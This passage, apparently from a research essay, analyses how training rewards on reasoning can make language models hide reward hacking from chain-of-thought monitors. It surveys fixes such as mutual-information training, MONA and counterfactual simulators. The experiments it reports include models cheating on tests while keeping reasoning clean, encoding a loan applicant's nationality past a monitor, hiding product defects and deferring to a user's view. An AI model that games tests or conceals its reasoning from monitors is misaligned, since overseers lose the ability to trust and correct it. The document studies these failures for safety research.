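Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. In an idealised version of training, the share of each kind of attempt grows at a percentage rate equal to its advantage, and the same formula holds throughout, with training time in place of 1/β. Hidden shortcuts take about five times as long to catch up with disclosed ones from the careful start as from the original one (5.7 against 1.1).

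Under the simple update described earlier for rare admissions, the pressure on a behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), so rare behaviours grow slowly at first. If the two kinds of shortcut competed only with each other under this rule, the protection from a careful start would last for about 64 times as much training. A developer who stops training early may therefore get much more protection than the logarithmic estimate.

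Limited exploration also helps, because an algorithm can't reinforce an attempt it never samples. A run of 100,000 attempts would contain about 100 hidden shortcuts if they start at 0.1%, but almost certainly none if they start at one in a billion. Under the formula, even shortcuts that start at one in a billion would eventually overtake the disclosed ones, at λ/β ≈ 19.5.

However, a model could move from full admission to silence in small steps. It could go from "I will return the expected outputs" to "I will handle the known cases", then to "I will handle the cases", and then leave the sentence out. If each version is only slightly less likely than the last and scores slightly higher with the grader, training can find them one after another. A low starting probability of complete concealment would then make the model look safer than it is.

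*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reasoning was exposed to reward. The reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of the model's reward hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% at the end. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while hacking-related words fell by 61%. In a comparable run without this exposure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

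In the formula's terms, the odds of disclosure fell by a factor of 4.5, from 7.9:1 to about 1.7:1. If the odds had started at 300:1, the same pressure would have lowered them to 66:1, and only 1.5% of the hacks would have been silent. But from Google's actual starting odds, a little over a third more pressure would have made silent hacks as common as disclosed ones. These figures come from one small run, and the projection assumes that the pressure would have stayed constant.

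### Choosing the examples for a warm start

One way to prepare a model is to collect its attempts, pick the good ones and train it to imitate them. With the original proportions, 1,000 attempts at the coding task contain 600 honest programs, 300 disclosed shortcuts and 100 hidden ones. If the developer inspects the code and removes 99 of the hidden shortcuts, the ratio of disclosed to hidden shortcuts becomes 300 to 1.

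If the developer instead reads only the reasoning and throws out every attempt that admits to cheating, 600 honest programs and 100 hidden shortcuts remain. The reasoning in these examples looks clean, but training on them teaches the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Removing only some of the admissions also does harm. Deleting nine tenths of them reduces the ratio of admitted to hidden shortcuts from 300:1 to 30:1, as would overlooking nine more hidden shortcuts.

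Keeping the disclosed shortcuts also teaches the model to take them. A possible compromise is to include examples in which the model notices a shortcut, writes about it and decides against it. This could preserve the habit of writing about shortcuts while giving the model less practice at using them. Finding the hidden shortcuts is as hard here as during reinforcement learning, but the developer has to do it only once and can choose tasks with extra tests that the model never sees.

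A commenter on Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading worried more broadly that imitating reasoning texts might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the texts come from a perfectly monitorable model. Without that lesson, the model might have learned to write about its misaligned aims in its reasoning. The commenter was unsure how much this matters, since a model trained without this imitation might reason in the style of its ordinary answers, which is hardly better for faithfulness. They guessed that imitation does little harm if it comes before the rest of training and does not make the model misbehave more widely.

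Some evidence suggests that a warm start can make reasoning more faithful. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with poor feedback, such as very few problems, noisy rewards, or rewards based on a majority vote among the model's own answers. Models that failed to learn had less faithful reasoning before reinforcement learning than those that succeeded. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning made it more faithful and allowed reinforcement learning to work. Training on examples without the reasoning did not, even after 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining. The model was most faithful when it received both extra pretraining and training on example reasoning.

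Developers therefore have a practical reason, besides safety, to want the model's reasoning to be faithful at the start. But none of these rewards penalised the model for admitting something, so the experiment does not show how long its reasoning would stay faithful under mixed feedback.

Choosing examples by their final answers would not guarantee that their reasoning is faithful. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters were trained to imitate reasoning on maths and coding problems. They often improved more with model-written examples than with correct human-written ones, even when every model-written example ended in a wrong answer. The paper suggests that model-written text is closer to what the model being trained would write, and that a failed solution often contains useful steps. This gives developers a reason to use other models' reasoning as examples,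 but that reasoning was itself shaped by those models' training.

### Habits passed from model to model

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes a common recipe in which a smaller model imitates reasoning written by a stronger one, such as DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 with a harmlessness reward that applied to its reasoning. A developer who trains a model to imitate R1 may therefore copy the effects of a process reward without using one.

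The same can happen inside one company. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier models. A later model may therefore inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Redwood expects that OpenAI's staff will find it very hard to detect such effects afterward, and is moderately concerned that flaws will be hard to fix in models trained substantially on flawed predecessors.

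The formula shows how a careful starting point could lose its effect over successive generations. Suppose a developer trains each generation with both rewards at β = 0.5 and uses its outputs as the next generation's starting point. The share of shortcuts disclosed would be 98% in the first generation, 85% in the second, 43% in the third and 9% in the fourth. Four rounds of this fairly gentle training reduce disclosure as much as one round at β = 0.125, because each KL penalty measures distance only from the previous model. If the developer dropped the process reward after the third generation, the share would stay at 43%, since outcome reward alone favours neither disclosed nor undisclosed shortcuts.

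A developer could avoid copying the teacher's reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small student models on a stronger teacher model's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. A KL penalty, computed on text the student had written earlier, kept the student close to its initial state. When the researchers turned reasoning back on, the student acted like the teacher but reasoned in its own style. With Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student's success rate on AppWorld, a test of agents, rose from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty space raised it to 35%.

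The method protects the student's style of writing, which may matter a lot if the teacher's reasoning has been under pressure to look good. It is less clear whether the method protects faithfulness. The student learns what to do without writing anything first, so the reasoning it later adds in its own style may have less influence on its actions. If the teacher takes shortcuts, the student practises taking them without acknowledging them. Kopiczko and colleagues set out to improve performance, and success rates can't show whether the reasoning is faithful.

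### A stronger penalty, or a different order

A developer could also keep the KL penalty strong. With 300 to 1 odds and λ = 1, any β above 0.175 leaves most shortcuts disclosed. But the penalty holds back rare good solutions as strongly as rare bad ones. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of finding a clever algorithm that passes every test honestly. The algorithm earns the full score on both rewards, as the hidden shortcut does, so the formula gives it the same final probability. At β = 0.5, the model would still find it in fewer than 1% of attempts. Developers use reinforcement learning largely to make rare successes common, and a penalty weak enough to allow that also lets hidden shortcuts become common.

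Perhaps, then, the two kinds of feedback should come one after the other. A developer might first use process feedback to teach good habits and then reward only results, so that the grader is no longer reading the reasoning when the pressure to cheat arrives. If both stages run to their optimum and the second KL penalty measures distance from the end of the first stage, the final probabilities are

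$p_i \propto \left(q_i\, e^{\lambda R_{\text{proc},i}/\beta}\right) e^{R_{\text{out},i}/\beta}$

This result is exactly the same as using both rewards together. From the original start at β = 0.5, the model again ends with 28% hidden shortcuts, and reversing the order of the stages makes no difference. If the penalty in the second stage instead measures distance from the original model, the optimum is the same as for outcome reward alone, so the process stage has no lasting effect.

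The order can still matter if the stages use different tasks. Suppose the process stage contains only problems with sound tests, where the model has no shortcuts to admit. The grader then has no admissions to penalise, and the outcome stage begins with the ratio of disclosed to hidden shortcuts unchanged. This is a better argument for putting process feedback first than the order alone, but it assumes the model doesn't learn more generally to keep its reasoning presentable.

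The opposite order starts with outcome reward, which makes shortcuts common, and the model writes about many of them. The grader then penalises every admission it sees, so this order produces the most penalties.

Existing experiments provide little evidence on which order is better for faithfulness. Uesato and colleagues put process feedback first by having their model imitate human solutions before training it on final answers, but they measured correctness rather than faithfulness. *Monitorability Is Trainable* suggests putting a repair stage at the end and reports improvement in three kinds of model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

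### How well models control their reasoning

Hidden shortcuts may be rare at the start partly because models are bad at controlling what they write while they reason. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this ability, or "controllability". The test has over 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word or use only lowercase letters. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

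Thirteen models had controllability scores between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still did not follow it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but longer reasoning lowered the scores. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on maths cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that deliberate control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but warned that it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

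Controllability scores turned out to be easy to raise. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) trained four open models on 240 examples each. He made the examples by editing a model's normal reasoning to follow an instruction, for instance by deleting the commas or translating it. Average controllability on OpenAI's test, which mostly uses different instructions, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. After training, one model followed an instruction to begin and end its reasoning on a genomics problem with a sentence saying the reasoning was not suspicious. Before training, it had left out the sentence at the end.

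Such a small number of examples probably did not teach the models a new skill. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks they already had the ability, and that accidental pressure during ordinary training might also bring it out. He points out that scores rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI seemed at least slightly unsure why. He did not show that the extra control made any model harder to monitor.

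GPT-5.2's odds of following such an instruction are about seven times GPT-5's. If the odds of a hidden shortcut rose by the same factor, the increase would use up ln 7 ≈ 1.9 of the 5.7 that a careful start provides on the scale of the worked example. This is only an illustration, since following an instruction to leave out a word is very different from hiding a plan that nobody asked about. Developers also may not notice such a change when it happens. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

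OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. The reinforcement learning result seems to contradict the earlier tenfold drop, but both could be true, because the drop came from training one small model only on maths, where following instructions about the reasoning earns no reward. Frontier models train on far more varied tasks, some of which reward following instructions closely, and that habit could spread to the reasoning. The result for model-generated data is another reason to worry about inheritance.

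### Models that need less writing

In the same study, OpenAI also measured what models can do without a chain of thought, and found that this ability improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the pretrained model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight would score 8. Lowering perplexity is more or less the purpose of pretraining. OpenAI calls its two measures, controllability and ability without written reasoning, imperfect proxies for monitorability, but takes them together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

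draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that perplexity and this ability move together, and called on all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. If the pattern holds, pretraining works in two directions. It gives a model the habit of reasoning in ordinary language, and better pretraining makes the habit less necessary.

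Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models before release, suggest that the change has been quick. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

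According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute told the models what to leave out, and has no figures on how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

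A model like this has a weaker starting position for two reasons. It is more likely to take a shortcut without planning it in writing, which worsens the starting odds. It also loses less by leaving the plan out. In general, with $q_D$ and $q_H$ for the starting probabilities of disclosed and hidden shortcuts, the two become equally common when

$\dfrac{1}{\beta} = \dfrac{\ln(q_D/q_H)}{\lambda\,\Delta R_{\text{proc}} + \Delta R_{\text{out}}}$

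As before, Δ is the hidden shortcut's reward minus the disclosed one's. With the careful start of 300 to 1 and λ = 1, the even point is at 1/β = 5.7 if the model can carry out the shortcut perfectly without writing about it. If it passes only half the tests that way, Δ is 0.5 and the even point moves to 11.4. If it passes a tenth of them, the even point is at 57, and if it passes none, training never favours concealment.

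A model's need to write can therefore protect its reasoning much more than good starting odds can, because the even point grows only with the logarithm of the odds but is inversely proportional to the denominator. When a model improves from passing half the tests without a written plan to passing all of them, the even point falls from 11.4 back to 5.7. To raise it to 11.4 again, the developer would have to improve the starting odds from 300:1 to 90,000:1.

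## Can the two kinds of feedback be combined so that the reasoning stays faithful?

A developer who rewards the reasoning could score it on how well it explains the answer that follows, rather than on whether it looks acceptable. Both are process-based feedback, but they treat an admission of cheating in opposite ways. If a model writes "I will return the expected outputs" and then produces a program that contains a table of those outputs, a grader scoring appearance would penalize the reasoning, while a grader scoring explanation would reward it for describing the program accurately.

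In the coding example, the grader of appearances gave full marks to honest work and hidden shortcuts, and nothing to disclosed shortcuts. Suppose an ideal grader of explanations gives full marks whenever the reasoning matches the code, so honest work and disclosed shortcuts get 1 and hidden shortcuts get 0. With the original starting probabilities, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Rewards | Intended method | Disclosed shortcut | Hidden shortcut |
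|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Outcome and appearance | 61% | 11% | 28% |
| Outcome and explanation | 41% | 56% | 3% |

Only the appearance reward directly reinforces concealment. With the explanation reward, the model still cheats in 59% of attempts because the tests reward cheating, but it discloses nearly all of the cheating. The explanation reward also gives full marks to honest work, so the model has no reason to cheat in order to confess, as it did when the developer rewarded only admissions.

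An explanation reward can also tie the answer to the text. The appearance reward dropped out of the earlier formula for the answer because it depended only on the reasoning. A reward that depends on both the reasoning and the answer stays in:

$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x, c)\, e^{[R_{\text{out}}(y) + \lambda R_{\text{exp}}(c, y)]/\beta}$

Hidden shortcuts made up 31% of the attempts with clean-looking reasoning under either of the other schemes. Here they make up 6%.

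This grader is imaginary, so researchers have to reward something measurable instead, and the substitutes differ in what they miss.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

One substitute is mutual information, the amount of uncertainty about the answer that the reasoning removes:

$I(y; c \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, c)$

Suppose a model cheats in half its attempts and mentions cheating in half of them. If the mentions are unrelated to the cheating, they carry no information about it. If the model mentions cheating exactly when it cheats, they carry one bit per attempt. They also carry one bit if it mentions cheating exactly when it doesn't cheat, since a reader who knew this could still predict perfectly whether it cheated.

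*Monitorability Is Trainable* turns this quantity into a training objective. It takes the estimate $\hat I$ from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which combined it with task and monitor rewards, and uses it alone in a separate stage after ordinary training:

$\max_\pi\ \mathrm{LCVaR}_{0.75}(\hat I) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,\pi_0(y \mid x, c)\big) \le \epsilon$

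LCVaR averages the lowest 75% of the scores, so the model gains nothing by making its most informative reasoning even more informative. The constraint uses the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It limits how far the model's answers after a given text can move from the starting model's answers after the same text. To invent a private code, the model would have to attach new answers to old texts, which the constraint discourages.

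This stage needs no labels or monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning they had first made worse.

Training GPT-OSS-120B for brevity on hard science questions cut its median reasoning from 881 tokens to 261. Its monitorability score, which combines coverage and legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On the AIME maths contest, it recovered only 24%. A plain reward for longer reasoning raised the science score slightly more, but used about 750 tokens on average, compared with 515 for the new training.

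Another model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, had learned to hide its cheating under mixed feedback like that in the earlier coding experiment. Hidden tests then showed which programs really worked:

| Further training | Attempts that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
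| Mutual information, averaged over all scores | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Mutual information, lowest 75% of scores | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| The same without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from less cheating rather than more disclosure, as the monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining cheating. Preventing cheating seems to work better than correcting it later, since models in the earlier experiment that had the mutual-information reward from the start cheated in only 12% of attempts.

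The researchers then gave the repaired model's reasoning to the original cheating model and let it write the programs. It got 47.6% of them right, up from 12.0% with its own reasoning and close to the repaired model's 48.2%. The original model could already write honest programs after honest reasoning, and the training mainly made such reasoning more common. The researchers call this replacement, and they use revelation for cases where the model keeps cheating but starts to say so. Replacement only works if the model can already solve the problem honestly. On a problem too hard for that, this training could only make it admit the cheating or leave the cheating hidden.

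The remaining model was a customer-support assistant. Its developers had trained it on synthetic documents that taught it to hide product defects and said that a monitor would read its reasoning. The reasoning became harder to monitor, even though nobody had rewarded or penalised it. Before the new training, the assistant denied the defect in 56% of cases where there was one, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. Afterwards, it denied the defect in 25% of cases, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

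The method also helped undamaged models. A monitor read part of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning about a harmful request and predicted whether the model's response would be unsafe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75% on one test and by about 5 points on two others, although the reasoning became slightly shorter. The gains on science questions were small. The undamaged GPT-OSS-120B's monitorability score rose from 3.79 to 3.84, while the median length of its reasoning grew by 44%. The share of its reasoning texts with at least one passage that clearly affected the final answer rose from 42% to 45%, which is well within the margin of error.

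### Informative without being explanatory

Text can be informative about an answer without describing how the model reached it, as when the reasoning contains only the answer. On 50 science questions, the researchers replaced a trained model's reasoning in several ways and computed the mutual-information score, in thousandths of a nat per answer token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The original reasoning scored 100, the bare answer 103, and the original reasoning with the answer added 105. The objective therefore doesn't favor an explanation over a copied answer. The model seems to keep writing explanations because it already tends to write them and because of the constraint, which the bare answer strained more than the original reasoning did.

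After the programming model's repair, 35% of its reasoning texts contained a copy of the program, but copying explains little of that model's improvement. Before the repair, the monitor caught 1% of the cheating. After it, the monitor still caught 36% when the researchers deleted the copies, and 27% in reasoning that had never contained a copy.

Rationalisation is harder to rule out. Suppose a biology question mentions the professor who favours B, and the model picks B in 60% of attempts and C in the rest. Its reasoning always argues for the option it picks and never mentions the professor. A reader can predict the answer from the reasoning every time, so the reasoning carries 0.97 bits of information about the answer, the maximum possible. It would get the highest score even though it omits the influence a monitor most needs to know about.

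The objective also can't reward an explanation when the question already determines the answer. The loan model followed its nationality rule for 99.5% of applicants, so someone who saw the application and knew the rule could predict almost every recommendation. Less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty would remain, so even an explanation that fully disclosed the rule would receive almost no reward.

The researchers found some direct signs of better faithfulness. In the programming model, Yu and colleagues' truncation score rose from 0.022 to 0.135. Another language model judged that the program followed the plan in the reasoning in 79% of cases, up from 7%. On one of the harmful-request tests, however, the truncation score fell from 0.041 to 0.015 while agreement between reasoning and response rose from 83% to 93%. The reasoning on that test described the decision better, which helps a monitor,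 but it had less influence on the decision, so it passes only one kind of faithfulness test.

### Rewarding predictions about changed questions

Asking what the model would have answered without the professor's remark would reveal that its reasoning left the remark out. Hase and Potts use this test in training. They run the model on two-option questions with and without a cue such as the professor's opinion. A second language model, the simulator, reads the model's response with the cue and predicts what it answers without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

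When the simulator predicts incorrectly, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten tries to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. It penalizes the model for reasoning that hides its deference to professors, but not for the deference itself. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. The trained model first argues that it was wrong and then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

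On SNLI, a set of problems about what one sentence implies about another, the share of cue-changed answers that a monitor detected rose from 12% to 87%, and its false alarm rate was below 3%. The low false alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise score well by attributing every answer to the cue. Across four datasets, the geometric mean of the monitor's sensitivity and specificity rose by 31 to 48 points.

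Rewriting was also much faster than reinforcement learning on the same score, taking two hours to reach a level that took reinforcement learning more than ten hours. Reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting left it about the same length.

The gains carried over to persuasive cues that the model had not seen in training, and a smaller model trained on one dataset improved on three others. The gains hardly carried over to dissuasive cues, which argue against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect. In one model, the monitor's score rose from 34% to 72% on persuasive cues but only from 53% to 57% on dissuasive ones. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to a question, such as asking for the least likely cause instead of the most likely. Predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets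 that gain came from answers that were easier to predict without the reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these changes, nor did training on these changes help with cues.

The models usually lost 1 to 2 points of accuracy. Hase and Potts suspect that a reward for correct answers would prevent the loss, but they did not add one. Their results show that a model can learn to disclose these influences, but not how well it would keep disclosing them if that reward were added. Someone also has to choose which changes to a question to test, and a developer who doesn't think to vary the patient's sex will not train the model to mention it.

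### Making the answer go through the text

It is also possible to change how the model learns from an ordinary outcome reward, without adding a reward for the reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from three conditions that the reasoning should meet:

- **Sufficiency:** the text determines the answer, so $H(y \mid c)$ is low.
- **Completeness:** once someone has the text, the question tells them nothing more about the answer, so $I(x; y \mid c) \approx 0$.
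- **Necessity:** altering the text alters the answer.

If a hint changes the answer but leaves the reasoning almost unchanged, completeness fails, because the question partly determined the answer without going through the reasoning. Jia and colleagues try to stop training from strengthening this direct route. In one version, the answer tokens cannot attend to the question while the algorithm computes the update, so the model can improve its answer only by using the reasoning. In another, called CoT Gradient, only the positions in the reasoning text contribute to the weight update. The model still generates its attempts and receives rewards as usual.

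They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing visible tests. Under every method, the model learned to pass nearly all of those tests, often by using a table of expected outputs, but only about 32% of its programs passed hidden tests. The table almost never appeared in the reasoning after ordinary training, but it appeared much more often with CoT Gradient and two of the three other versions. A 12-billion-parameter model gave similar results. None of the versions stopped the cheating. The detector looked for lookup code in the reasoning, so it would miss a plan or confession written only in words.

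The benefit also extended to a situation not included in training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient and ordinary training led to similar accuracy, and both models followed the hints about equally often. But as ordinary training continued, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 90% of the cases where the model followed it, though the model often did not say explicitly that it had relied on the hint.

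These conditions share a weakness with mutual information. They test whether information passes through the text, but a monitor also needs to know where the information came from. Suppose the professor's remark leads the model to write one-sided biology, and the answer follows entirely from that biology. The text determines the answer, nothing bypasses the text, and altering it would change the answer, so the reasoning meets all three conditions without mentioning the professor.

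The measures are imperfect too. Jia and colleagues compared a model that acknowledged hints in 89% of cases with one that did so in 54%, and one of their measures of necessity ranked the two in the wrong order. The versions that block attention to the question also need extra memory and computation that grow with the square of the text's length. This made them impractical for the 7-billion-parameter maths experiment, though CoT Gradient avoids most of the extra memory and computation.

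### Does training on one measure improve the others?

Sun and colleagues found that training a model on one faithfulness test often fails to improve its results on the others. Their framework, FaithMATE, samples several reasoning texts for each question, scores them on one test, and picks the most and least faithful. The model then learns either to imitate the best text or to prefer it to the worst.

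One test of faithfulness makes the model unlearn the knowledge in a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. The other tests are text-based, meaning they alter the written reasoning. Training on the unlearning test improved the text-based scores in 24 of 30 comparisons on one dataset and 23 of 25 on the other. Training on the text-based tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons. Gains on one text-based test carried over to another less often.

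Training a model to do better on one test of faithfulness can lower its score on another. One test inserts a mistake into the reasoning and gives credit if the answer changes, and another paraphrases the reasoning and gives credit if the answer stays the same. In 8 of 12 settings, training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse. A model can do well on inserted mistakes by reacting to any change in its reasoning, including changes that keep the meaning the same.

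Accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points on average on the easier dataset and hardly changed on the harder one. But faithfulness improved only slightly, by an average of 0.020 when the model learned from pairs and 0.013 when it learned only from the best texts, on scores that range at most from −1 to 1. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions. The unlearning test is hard to apply to maths or code, since making a model forget a number or an operator would disrupt its answers to many unrelated problems.

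Sun and colleagues also left out the hint test, so their results don't show whether any of this training would make a model admit to using a hint.

### Rewarding each step without its later results

Other designs keep a reward for process and a reward for outcome but control which parts of the model's behaviour each one trains. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply this idea to tasks with several steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step i on its own reward and on the rewards of every later step, with a discount factor γ. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, $a_i$, which is an estimate of how useful the step will be:

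$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$

The overseer has to give this estimate without seeing what the step leads to, because if approval depends on observed results, a model can again benefit from setting up later rewards.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the task well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point, and that the program later earns 0.6 points with the thorough tests and 1 point with the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds these rewards, so the trivial tests lead to 2 points and the thorough ones to 1.6. MONA counts only the first step's reward when training that step, so both kinds of test earn 1 point, and an overseer's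 approval can then favour the thorough ones.

The real model behaved much like this. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. It scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate, high-quality set. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set.

Another experiment is closer to Kokotajlo's worry. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then use the rewritten text to decide on the loan. Nationality helped predict the rewarded decision, and a monitor checked the rewritten text for any mention of it. Ordinary training applied both kinds of feedback to the rewritten text, and the model learned to encode the nationality in a way the monitor missed. MONA prevented this because the rewritten text was not rewarded for making the later decision more accurate. MONA also prevented a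 simple simulated agent from blocking a camera to collect the same reward twice.

A developer could apply MONA to a chain of thought by treating the reasoning as one step and the answer as the next. In the coding example, that means training the reasoning only on the appearance reward and the code only on the tests. At β = 0.5, hidden shortcuts end up at 29%, about the same as under ordinary mixed feedback. The model can still write clean reasoning and then cheat in the code, because that cheating takes only one step. MONA does remove the reward for developing a euphemism that helps the model cheat in the code. But if the model already uses such a euphemism, and the overseer approves of it as much as an honest plan, training does not change how often the model uses it.

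Cutting the link would mean a large loss of performance. Reasoning models improve largely because training reinforces reasoning that leads to right answers, and under this scheme the reasoning would improve only as far as the overseer could recognise good reasoning in advance. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. A MONA agent will not learn strategies that nobody understands, whether they are harmful or excellent, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They do not recommend the method for today's systems because they think the possible harm is too limited to justify the loss. For long tasks, a developer could cut the link only between actions and still let outcomes train the reasoning before each action. That would keep more of the performance but would not address mixed feedback within a single step.

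### One model to reason and another to write

Another way to separate the signals is to use two models. One, the reasoner, reads the question and writes the chain of thought. The other, the writer, reads both and produces the answer the user sees. A reward for correct results trains the reasoner, and a reward for tone, safety and presentation trains only the writer. If the reasoner writes "the user is wrong about this drug", the writer can learn to say so politely without any pressure on the reasoner to stop writing it.

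Separate weights also stop the habit of writing safe-looking answers from spreading to the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewards on answers can reach the reasoning in another way, because safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely and training reinforces the two together. Using two models prevents this only if the reward for presentation never reaches the reasoner. The paper tested a remedy for each problem, and both monitorability and task performance improved over regular training, so protecting the reasoning does not always reduce performance.

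One model can use another's reasoning. The cheating programming model wrote almost as many correct programs from the repaired model's reasoning as the repaired model did, though the two models were closely related. But a developer who uses two models has to train and run both, and the one that writes the answer has to process the whole chain of thought before it can begin. The rewards are also hard to divide when a person gives advice a single rating that reflects both its substance and its tone. If the system is an agent, someone also has to decide which model chooses the actions.

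The separation protects the reasoner from pressure to look good but does not make the system's answer depend on the reasoning. A capable writer that can see the question could ignore the reasoning and take a shortcut. Hiding the question from the writer, as in Ought's modular design, would prevent this, but the writer would then lack any detail that the reasoner left out. A reasoner trained on a flawed outcome reward can still pass on a hack without mentioning it, as happened through the long lists of topics in Yan and Hewitt's length task.

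### If any reward on reasoning can be gamed

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that a model will find a way to earn the reward without doing what the reward was for, and there is plenty of evidence for this in the experiments. When *Monitorability Is Trainable* removed the constraint in the science experiment, the reasoning grew from 515 tokens to 1,931, accuracy fell from 47% to 27%, and even the monitorability score went down. With the simple reward for length, the programming model padded its reasoning with copies of its program, and 179 of the customer-support model's 800 attempts never finished.

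But the consequences of gaming a reward depend on what it grades. Suppose a hidden shortcut completely fools the grader of explanations in the coding example. If honest work and admissions still get full marks, every kind of attempt scores the same, so the process reward makes no difference and the model ends up with 16% hidden shortcuts, as it would with outcome reward alone. If a hidden shortcut completely fools the grader of appearances, the model ends up with 28%, so adding that reward makes hidden shortcuts more common.

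The objection therefore applies most strongly to appearance rewards and to any reward for satisfying a particular monitor. It is also a strong objection to training on a single faithfulness score, as the conflict between inserted mistakes and paraphrases shows. Counterfactual prediction is harder to game because the simulator's prediction has to match what the model does on the changed question, so a false confession lowers the reward. The model could still learn to name the kinds of cue that developers test and omit the rest. Mutual information can be gamed through copied answers and rationalisation, and its protection against private codes depends on the constraint. CoT Gradient and the two-model design have no separate reasoning reward to game, but both still depend on an outcome reward that a model may earn by cheating. In MONA, a model can still earn the overseer's approval by making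 a bad step look promising.

A developer can limit the damage by keeping some tests out of training. This matters most when the developer uses the results to reassure other people. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments it makes that a system is safe enough to train or use. If a company trained a model to raise its mutual-information score and then cited that score in a safety case, the score would be weak evidence that the reasoning was faithful. A hint test left out of training, or a monitor the model had never encountered, would provide better evidence. The researchers who developed the mutual-information method have not yet established whether its gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring, so a developer would need to repeat the held-out tests after every later stage of outcome-based training.
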